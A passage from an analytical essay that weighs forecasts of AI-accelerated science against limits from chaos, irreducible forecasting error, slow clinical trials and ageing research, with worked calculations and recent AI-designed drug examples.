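New experimental methods and instruments also take time to develop. Before anyone can trust cells in a dish as a substitute for animals, researchers have to show that the two give the same results, which requires running the slow experiments alongside the quick ones. The Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build. Kelly could therefore be right about the first years after a superintelligence appeared, and Amodei about later ones. Amodei says the key question is how fast the change happens and in what order, and his framework does not answer it.

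He applies the same reasoning to AI research. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit progress. Ord makes a related point with his minimum generation time.

Genewein and colleagues also include limits from logic and the theory of computation, which Amodei leaves out. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Other problems can be solved in principle, but every known method takes too long. If the work doubles with each item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Such limits often concern the worst case, as Genewein and colleagues note, and approximate answers are frequently good enough in practice.

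Some supposed limits of this sort are also only conjectures. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues mention include candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving a standard family of logic problems takes time that grows exponentially with their size. These refutations may turn out to be wrong.

Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits is little help in predicting what a superintelligence could do in practice. Most of the limits are too remote from practical problems. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, but knowing this doesn't help predict whether anyone can cure pancreatic cancer.

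### Chaos

Intrinsic complexity is the factor that Amodei thinks intelligence can do least about, and chaos is the clearest case of it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. If the first measurements are off by $e_0$ and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$, it stays useful for

$$T = \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right) \text{ days}$$

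If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times better extend the forecast by just under ten days ($\log_2 1000$). Measurements a million times better add about twenty. Adding a whole year would require measurements about $10^{110}$ times better, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. More computing power does not help, because the error comes from the starting data. Real weather does not follow such a simple rule, but in any system whose errors grow exponentially, even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only slightly.

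A problem can be soluble even when the system behind it is unpredictable. Unpredictability rules out plans that depend on long-range forecasts, but it does much less harm to plans that rely on protection or constant adjustment. Deutsch remarked in his KERA interview that a winter in Oxford would kill anyone without technology such as clothing. People survive those winters without knowing in June what the weather will be on a given day in January. Frequent correction can also replace prediction. A person can keep a broom balanced on a hand by watching it and moving the hand, even though nobody could predict an hour ahead which way it would tip.

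### How close people already are to the limit

Chaos is one source of irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner can remove because the data do not settle the outcome. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability they gave, $q$, and the outcome $x$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If $p$ is the best probability that the available evidence supports, the expected score is

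$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-x)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Better reasoning can reduce the second term to zero, but it can't change the first. Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22, while a perfect reasoner would say 70 per cent and have an expected score of 0.21. Perfect reasoning would therefore reduce the error by less than 5 per cent. New evidence could reduce it much further, since a reliable poll might move $p$ close to 0 or 1.

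The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of life resembles this election. The economist Noah Smith quotes them at length in a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, about why the world has changed so little since AI became so capable. They believe that relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI can leave people far behind. In many others, they think, human error is already close to the minimum possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

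Chollet makes a related claim in posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes. He sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, which fits his earlier definition of it as learning efficiency, and he rejects the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where any further improvement is slight once the ball is nearly spherical. He grants that individual humans are not quite at the bound, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

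The theory that Genewein and colleagues use supports part of this, since it sets a theoretical limit on learning efficiency. They describe AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable theory of its surroundings, gives simpler theories more weight and updates the weights with each observation. On average over all computable environments, no method of prediction could make fewer mistakes than AIXI's.

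The two sides disagree about how far people are below that ceiling. Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts the intelligence of AI organisations. AIXI can't settle the dispute because no computer can run it, and Chollet doesn't measure the gap either. The gap may also vary between tasks. Smith says that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart, normal man when discussing where to have lunch.

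### Mathematics and forecasting

If experiments slow discovery down, AI should make the fastest progress in fields that don't need them. Mathematics is the purest example, and it advanced extremely fast in 2026. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be.

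Genewein and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI in which AI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, though that number doesn't show how many are important. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The others may contain unnoticed errors. A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to judge whether that is the statement mathematicians care about.

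Even allowing generously for errors, these results count against the idea that intelligence could not go much beyond that of the best human thinkers. Smith calls solving the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős "almost child's play" for the best models. Chollet could reply that the machines won through speed and memory, not greater intelligence. He may be right, but his bound would then matter less to the practical question, because a proof is equally useful either way.

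The same results are compatible with Kelly's argument, since we would expect them if the pace of discovery depends on how quickly people or machines can test their guesses. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day without any work outside the data centre. The software results that Genewein and colleagues list can also be checked by computer. In one, AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and running the new version shows whether it works.

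Forecasting is a harder test for the hopeful view because the evidence often leaves the answer open. If an AI won a season-long tournament in which people and programs forecast real events, the win would show that AI can compete with good human forecasters.

It would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less, as the election example shows. Someone has to come first in a forecasting contest even when everyone is close to the irreducible error, and the winner may just be lucky. Suppose a contest has fifty independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 70 per cent. A perfect forecaster who always says 70 per cent would have a better total score than a rival who always says 60 only about 78 per cent of the time. The rival would win the rest by luck, and luck would matter even more in a large field of rivals who erred in different ways.

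Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not gain a meaningful advantage over trained people, especially teams, on geopolitical questions. To refute this, AI systems would have to beat such teams by a clear margin on many such questions. Winning season after season would be much stronger evidence than a single win.

### What computers add besides intelligence

Smith accepts that intelligence may have diminishing returns, but argues in Noahpinion that AI could transform the economy anyway. His first reason is that AI can be copied. Nobody knows how to raise birth rates by much, so the supply of human minds is more or less fixed, and he expects it to shrink. People can increase the supply of artificial minds by building more data centres. This would help most with work that divides into independent parts. A million copies could each study a different protein at the same time, but they could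 not finish a two-year experiment in one year.

Smith also expects AI to collect knowledge that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. He believes nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company does it. The skill is made up of many small tricks spread across its employees, some of whom don't realise they are using them. Chinese rare-earth refiners have a similar advantage after four decades of practice.

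Smith suggests that companies could record their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors throughout the plant. AI could then use the combined data to propose small improvements. Many would fail, and the company would keep the ones that worked. This would require processing a lot of data quickly rather than exceptional intelligence. Smith gives no example of a factory that has done it. His proposal also relies on experiments, as Kelly would expect, although a trial on a production line may take an afternoon, while one in medicine takes years.

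Smith's boldest idea is that there may be "cloud laws", regularities that technology could exploit but that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. His example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication, with little success. Then AI systems learned to write like people, though nobody fully understands how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air also follow laws of this kind, somewhere between simple rules and chaos. If they do, AI could control things that no group of scientists will ever understand, and Chollet would be wrong to think that people with good tools can keep up.

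No one knows whether other subjects resemble language in this way. Such patterns were unusually easy to look for in language because people had already written so much text. Even so, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Researchers have no comparable record of what happens inside a fusion reactor, and they can add to their existing data only by running reactors.

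The economy is a more promising candidate. Amodei suspects that it behaves like a chaotic system, which people have to manage mostly from the bottom up. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave Amodei the counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If Brynjolfsson is right, those companies may have found something like a cloud law in the records of millions of purchases and journeys, but they had to collect those records first.

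## From better ideas to cures for disease and ageing

Developing a new medicine takes years, and most of that time is spent waiting rather than thinking. Amodei nevertheless thinks biology is probably the field where scientific progress could most improve human life. Whether AI could deliver that progress within a decade depends on how much of that waiting it can eliminate.

### From target to approval

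Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity researchers want to change. Most targets are proteins. The table shows the stages from target to patient.

| Step | What people do | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Work out which molecule drives the disease | Mostly thinking, with experiments to check the idea |
| Drug molecule | Design or search for a compound that acts on the target | Mostly thinking, then making and testing compounds |
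| Cell and animal tests | Look for poisonous effects and signs of benefit | Mostly waiting for cells and animals |
| Phase I trial | Give the drug to a small group, mainly to judge its safety | Mostly waiting for permission, volunteers and results |
| Phase II trial | Look for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients | Mostly waiting |
| Phase III trial | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group | Mostly waiting, often for years |
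| Approval | Regulators examine the results | Reading and judgement |

Conventional methods take about four and a half years to produce a drug ready for human trials, according to Tong's *AI drug startup touts promising advance in treating lung disease*. The estimate comes from Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the AI drug company Insilico Medicine and has some interest in making conventional methods look slow. Getting from phase I to launch takes about ten years on average, according to the consultancy McKinsey. Bain, another consultancy, reports that trial timelines have grown by more than a third over the past decade.

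KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve only about 12 per cent of drug candidates, and that this share has barely changed in decades although companies spend some $140 billion a year on human testing. Phase II is the hardest step. About 29 per cent of drugs get through it, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. The average for phase III is about 58 per cent, according to *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* by the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo.

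### The compressed 21st century

Amodei calls his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years the "compressed 21st century". He bases it on past progress in biology, more than half of which he thinks comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or change them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing tool CRISPR, cheap DNA sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogramme them to attack a cancer.

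Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than a long random search. Many of the projects were cheap or began as afterthoughts. Scientists could also have made some of them much earlier. They had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so he expects that AI could pursue hundreds at once.

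This is a good argument for faster discovery, though the CRISPR example supports it less clearly because part of the 25-year wait was for data. Biologists worked out that bacteria use CRISPR against viruses only after they matched pieces of it to viral DNA, which somebody first had to sequence. It is a weaker argument for faster cures. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023, eleven years after the experiments that made CRISPR an editing tool.

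Amodei expects nearly all natural infectious diseases to become reliably preventable or treatable, and thinks new cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95 per cent or more. He expects doctors to prevent Alzheimer's disease once better measurements reveal its cause, although they may not be able to reverse existing damage. He also predicts that most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, will be curable, and that the human lifespan will reach about 150 years.

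Amodei offers these as guesses, and his prediction about cancer goes well beyond the trend he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades. At that pace they would be 64 per cent lower after 50 years and 87 per cent lower after 100, and a fall of 95 per cent would take almost 150 years. His prediction about mental illness has less support. He once built probes for studying small groups of brain cells, but he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

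### How much faster one project could go

Suppose that nobody can shorten a share $f$ of a project's time, and that AI does everything else $k$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}$$

A tenfold speed-up needs an $f$ of 10 per cent or less, even if $k$ is infinite. A drug takes four and a half years before the trials and ten from phase I to launch, or 14.5 years in total. If the last ten years stay as they are, $f$ is 69 per cent, and an AI that produced the perfect molecule on the first day would make the project only 1.45 times faster.

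To go ten times faster, everything from choosing a target to launching the drug would have to fit into about 17 months. Amodei thinks a drug that works really well could get through its trials and approval in about a year, which would make his forecast arithmetically possible. If trials of good drugs still take five years, no single drug could be developed ten times faster.

### Many projects at once

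The limit of $1/f$ applies to a single project, but progress in medicine also depends on how many projects run at once, and a million AI biologists could run a great many. Amodei grants that experiments have a "latency" that nobody can remove, but he also expects "massive parallelism". He therefore doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

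Running more drug projects in parallel doesn't shorten the initial delay. Suppose companies start ten times as many projects in 2030 as they did in 2029, and AI has cut the design stage to 18 months, so that each project takes 11.5 years. Patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs each year, but the first of the extra drugs would reach them in 2041, after Amodei's window of 5 to 10 years had ended.

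The delay also limits how often researchers can learn from a failure and try again. Amodei expects that a treatment would need "a few tries". Researchers can fit ten tries into a decade if each takes one year, but only one if each takes ten. Better judgement would help a great deal even if trials became no shorter. If AI raised the share of candidates that succeed from 12 per cent to 50 per cent, researchers would need an average of two attempts to get one approved drug, instead of about eight.

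Running many trials at once takes money and patients as well as ideas. Ten times as much human testing would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at today's prices. The trials would also compete for volunteers, and patient recruitment is already the main bottleneck, according to Drug Discovery News. Basic research in biology depends less on patients and regulators, so biology could speed up tenfold while medicine lagged well behind.

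### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence now has a mathematical treatment. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, as Tadepalli does for AI research. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth model underlies the calculations of the feedback loop.) Let $Z$ be the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and let $r(j)$ be how much they get done at task $j$. Then

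$$\dot{Z} = \zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\, dj\right]^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

The constant $\zeta$ sets the overall pace, and $\varphi$ determines whether further progress gets easier or harder. The bracketed term is an average over all the tasks. The lower $\theta$ is, the more the worst-performed tasks lower that average. $\theta$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\theta)$, so a $\theta$ of −1 gives a $\sigma$ of ½.

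Jones asks how much faster progress would become if AI were infinitely good at the tasks it performs and the research budget stayed the same. When $\theta$ is −1, his answers follow a simple rule:

$$\text{greatest speed-up} = \frac{1}{(\text{share of today's budget spent on tasks AI can't do})^2}$$

He starts from a laboratory that spends two-thirds of its budget on people and a third on machines and materials. If all its machines became infinitely productive but people still did all their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of what the non-labour spending covers, progress would be 1.44 times faster. If all the machines were infinitely productive and AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would be at most 4 times faster. If AI took over nine-tenths of the human tasks, the limit would be 225 times.

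By this rule, a tenfold speed-up is possible once the tasks that AI can't do account for less than about 32 per cent of spending. This is easier to meet than the 10 per cent limit on waiting time for a single project, because a laboratory can move the money it saves on cheap tasks to expensive ones, but nobody can use the months saved on designing a drug to make a liver react sooner. If half of a drug company's research budget goes on human trials and AI can do none of that work, Jones's limit is a fourfold speed-up.

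The value of −1 is roughly the median that Jones and a colleague found when they estimated $\theta$ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their data cover teams of people, not machines, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also notes that a computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times faster. He thinks AlphaFold transformed one task in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

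The history of drug research fits this picture well. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes Eroom's law, which the biotechnologist Jack Scannell named in 2012 by spelling "Moore" backwards. Since the 1950s, the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years, an increase of about a hundredfold over sixty years. In the same period, researchers gained computers, gene sequencing and robots that test thousands of compounds a day.

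Scannell gave several explanations, including that a new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones doctors already prescribe and that regulators have become more cautious. Greater intelligence would remove neither obstacle directly. Amodei could answer that the new tools made the easy tasks cheaper and left the hardest one, choosing the right target, to people who were mostly guessing. An AI that chose targets well would be a different kind of improvement from a faster robot. Eroom's law is not evidence either way, because nobody has tried such an AI yet.

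### Would better drugs need smaller trials?

Amodei responds to worries about trials mainly by arguing that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators cleared them in nine months.

The statistics support him up to a point. If $d$ is the average difference a drug makes, divided by the standard deviation among patients, a trial needs roughly

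$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A weak drug with a $d$ of 0.2 needs 400 in each group. A strong one with a $d$ of 1 needs 16.

Teslo thinks this reply confuses the quality of a drug with the speed of its trial. In an interview she discusses, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. But even a drug that is certain to work needs time in patients' bodies to show a benefit or cause side effects, and researchers still have to recruit volunteers, ship samples and satisfy regulators. Teslo is also an advocate on this issue, having co-founded a project that campaigns for easier trials.

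Her best example is osteoporosis, the thinning of bones in old age. One type of experiment on rats predicts the human response to osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and about 84 per cent of phase III trials succeed. But good prediction hasn't been enough to attract many companies, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone.

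A better drug would make such a trial smaller but not much shorter. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated patients break a hip within three years. Testing a drug that halves the risk takes about 2,400 patients in each group. Testing one that prevents every fracture takes about 400, but the patients must still be followed for three years. The COVID vaccine trials also depended on waiting for people to fall ill, but they produced results within months because the virus was spreading widely. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, more than 40,000 people took part and 170 fell ill, 162 of whom had received the placebo.

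Slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer drugs. American regulators usually accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, for blood cancers, but do so about half the time for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent, so shorter trials would increase the number of projects as well.

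Teslo also points out that AI systems for drug design learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, and that most animal results don't carry over to people. To predict human responses almost perfectly, these systems would need far more data from small, early trials in people, which take time. Policy changes could cut some of that time without any new science. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as American ones.

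### Drugs that AI helped to design

Several drugs that AI helped to design have reached human trials. AI contributed most to rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI proposed both the target and the molecule. Insilico reached a candidate drug in 18 months. Zhavoronkov estimates that this saves about three years, which would make a 14.5-year project 1.26 times faster.

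In the phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main purpose was to check safety, according to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Each of the four groups had only about 18 patients. Tong adds that some other measurements were inconclusive and that several patients developed liver injury.

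Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of phase III on 7 July 2026. About 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Zhavoronkov had already conceded that AI would not help much with this part: "The speed of traffic is the same for everybody."

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Its maker, Takeda (2026), reported that in two phase III trials, doctors rated the skin of 71.4 and 69.2 per cent of patients on zasocitinib as clear or almost clear after 16 weeks. This compared with 10.7 and 12.6 per cent on placebo, and 32.1 and 29.7 per cent on an older pill, apremilast. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed to a priority review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

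The result is good, but AI did not discover a new way to treat psoriasis, because Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a pill that acts on the same protein. In a direct comparison, more than two and a half times as many patients reached completely clear skin on zasocitinib as on that pill. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) lists two other new pills whose results look about as good, though comparisons between separate trials are unreliable.

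Zasocitinib also shows why a drug with a large effect can still need a large trial. About a dozen patients in each group would be enough to detect a difference as wide as 71 against 11 per cent, but Takeda's application contains results from nearly 3,000, partly because side effects are rarer than benefits. Serious medical problems occurred in 3 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and fewer than 1 per cent on placebo. A trial needs about 800 people in each group to tell 3 per cent from 1 per cent reliably. However well a drug works, a study of 3,000 people that finds no cases of a side effect can only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk above about 1 in 1,000.

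In September 2026, Westlake University announced that China's regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* calls it the country's first innovative drug developed with AI. A chemical screen of 49 billion compounds produced more than 100 promising ones, and an AI model cut these to nine in a few days. The team took three and a half years to get from discovering the candidate to finishing its trials. That is very fast, but a mild case of COVID-19 lasts days or weeks, so researchers soon know whether a treatment has worked. In the United States, the FDA had approved no drug discovered by AI when Singh (2026) reviewed the field in February in *AI in drug discovery*.

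Early signs suggest that AI also raises success rates. Companies built around AI get 45 per cent of their drugs through phase II, according to PYMNTS, compared with 29 per cent for the whole industry. If that held and nothing else changed, the overall approval rate would rise from 12 to almost 19 per cent. But the 45 per cent figure is based on few drugs, and these companies may have picked easier targets. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

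Other companies try to predict the results of trials instead of designing drugs. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients and gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known. It has been right about five out of six, according to KSL. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11 per cent of the time, so it is too early to tell whether the simulations work. If they do, companies could drop bad drugs sooner, which would save money and require fewer patients for testing, even if the remaining trials took as long as before.

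### Claude's enzyme and the work of the hands

AI has made its clearest gains in the steps that consist of thinking. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed small proteins that stick to a chosen target, succeeding with 14 of 15 targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, 22 to 35 per cent of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic considers typical. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic published the results itself.

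A month later, the company announced a discovery that it credited largely to Claude, and a dispute followed. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Amodei said the company suspected it had found a new mechanism for editing genes.

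Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication about the system.

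Outsiders can't tell who is right from what the two sides have published. If Anthropic is right, its agents took less than a day to do a search that would have taken an experienced scientist weeks or months. If Mestre's fear is justified, the speed is little evidence of what AI can find unaided. Either way, the slow work is still to come. Anthropic's researchers have not worked out what the viral sequences do or shown any gene editing, and no journal has reviewed the findings.

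Somebody also has to do the experiments. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Those with AI were not clearly better at completing the work as a whole. Bench work requires skills that people learn through practice, and written advice may not replace that practice. The models have improved a lot since then, and nobody has repeated the trial with newer ones. Amodei, however, imagines AI directing trained staff and laboratory robots rather than novices.

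### Why ageing is slow to study

A lifespan of 150 would need more than cures for the diseases that kill people now. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of dying within a year, roughly doubles with every eight years of adult life. If medicine reduced the hazard at every age to a fraction $c$ of its present level, each person would face the risk that someone younger faces today, and the difference in age would be

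$$8 \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{c}\right) \text{ years}$$

If cancer accounts for a quarter of the hazard, eliminating it would add about 3.3 years to people's lives. Removing 95 per cent of all causes of death at every age would add about 35. Adding the 75 years that Amodei predicts would require cutting the hazard to less than a six-hundredth of its present level. Jones makes the same point about organs. People need all of them, so if doctors cure the diseases of one, another soon becomes the cause of death.

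Slowing ageing itself would be far more effective, because the risk of death would then take longer to double. But it would be hard to prove that a drug slows ageing, because the drug would not make the body any younger and its benefit would build up only over years.

| Years on the drug | Fall in the hazard rate if ageing slows by a fifth | Fall in the hazard rate if ageing runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
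| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% |
| 10 | 16% | 35% |
| 20 | 29% | 58% |

The right-hand column describes a drug better than anything medicine has ever produced, but after a year it would have prevented only one death in 25. If researchers gave it to 70-year-olds, about 2 per cent of whom die each year, a five-year trial would need about 20,000 people to show that the drug saves lives, and a ten-year trial would need about 2,000. The argument that large effects make trials quick is weakest here, because even a drug with an enormous eventual effect prevents few deaths at first. Teslo reports that the size and length of such trials have deterred investors from funding work on ageing at all.

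Amodei sees the problem and thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable biomarker, a bodily measurement of how fast someone is ageing. Researchers could then test a drug for a year, check the marker and try again, instead of waiting for people to die. They already have candidate markers, such as epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA.

It is hard to know whether a marker can be trusted. Amodei asks for one that is "non-Goodhart-able", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Hair gets greyer with age, for example, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. In September 2026, Novartis found that a better marker can fail in the same way. Its drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood associated with heart disease, but KSL reports that the drug did not reduce the risk of a major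 heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial.

As with cells in a dish, researchers would first have to check a marker of ageing against the slow results it is meant to replace. They would need at least one treatment that both changes the marker and lengthens life, so validating the first marker could take as long as a full trial, though later drugs could then be tested faster. AI could shorten the process by finding promising markers in old medical records, but institutions can also be slow to accept them. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a substitute for fractures, even though most of the data already existed.

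### Whether there is a ceiling on lifespan

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and Amodei notes that doubling it again would give 150. He concedes that the next doubling would need different methods, because most of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. Living past 100 was rare in 1900 and still is. The longest-lived person on record is still Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122.

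Demographers disagree about whether that record is close to a natural limit. In 2016, Jan Vijg and two colleagues argued that the highest age at death had stopped rising in the 1990s and that people would very rarely live much beyond 115. Two years later, Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues studied Italians aged 105 and over and found that their risk of dying no longer increased with age. If that is true, there is no age at which death becomes certain.

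The disagreement makes little difference to anyone's chance of reaching 150 without new treatments. Barbi and her colleagues found a yearly risk of death close to a half. At that rate, a person aged 105 has about one chance in 130,000 of reaching 122, and about one in 35 trillion of reaching 150.

Amodei's claim is about people who do receive new treatments, and neither study is relevant to them. He points out that some turtles live for 200 years and that drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. The turtles show that no law of physics stops a large animal from living that long, but not that a human body could, since turtles differ from people in countless ways that took evolution a very long time to produce. The rats are more relevant, but a rat lives for only about three years, so researchers can see a drug's effect on its whole life in the time a single human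 trial takes.

He also raises the possibility of an "escape velocity", at which medicine adds years to people's lives faster than they live through them. Most people alive today might then live as long as they wanted, unless something other than ageing killed them. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. Confirming it would also be slow, because a treatment that keeps 80-year-olds healthy might still fail them at 120, and the first people to take it would not know for forty years.

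## Accidents and catastrophes that remain

Even if medicine ended disease and ageing, people would still drown, fall off ladders and die in house fires. Removing accidents could mean making them rare, or ensuring that nobody ever dies in one again. Engineers have often made particular kinds of accident rare. Preventing every accidental death is much harder, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up over a long enough life.

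### How long people would live without ageing

Suppose that ageing and disease are gone, and that everyone has the same hazard rate $h$ every year, whether they are 20 or 2,000 years old. The chance of still being alive after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

The mean lifespan is then $1/h$. The median, the age that half of people reach, is about $0.69/h$. It is lower than the mean because a few people live extremely long.

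If accidents were the only cause of death and killed 50 in every 100,000 people each year, the mean lifespan would be 2,000 years and the median about 1,390. About 61 per cent of people would reach the age of 1,000, but fewer than 1 per cent would reach 10,000. If accidental deaths fell to a tenth of that rate, the mean would be 20,000 years and the median about 13,900.

Ending one kind of accident would lengthen life less than one might expect. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts deaths on American roads at 36,640 last year, or about 11 per 100,000 people. If road deaths made up 11 of the 50 annual deaths per 100,000 in the example, preventing all of them would raise the mean lifespan from 2,000 years to about 2,560.

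A constant hazard rate is a simplification. If half the population faced a rate of 25 per 100,000 and the other half 75, the average at the start would still be 50, but the mean lifespan would be about 2,670 years. People who expected to live for millennia might also take fewer risks.

However small $h$ is, $e^{-ht}$ approaches zero as the years pass, so a risk that never drops below some fixed level makes death certain in the long run. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that a single individual can avoid this only if the risk keeps falling fast enough.

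Suppose someone's risk of dying in an accident totals 5 per cent over the first century and halves in each century after that. The total over all time is 10 per cent, so they have about a 90 per cent chance of never dying in an accident. If the risk instead falls to half its first-century level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total grows without limit and a fatal accident is eventually certain. Even so, half of the people facing this risk would live for nearly 60 million years.

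Sandberg and Armstrong doubt that any protection could reduce the risk of accidental death to zero. Quantum physics allows a minute chance that a person's head will suddenly end up away from their body. That chance is too small to plan for, but it means intelligence could postpone accidental death enormously without abolishing it.

### Self-driving cars as a test

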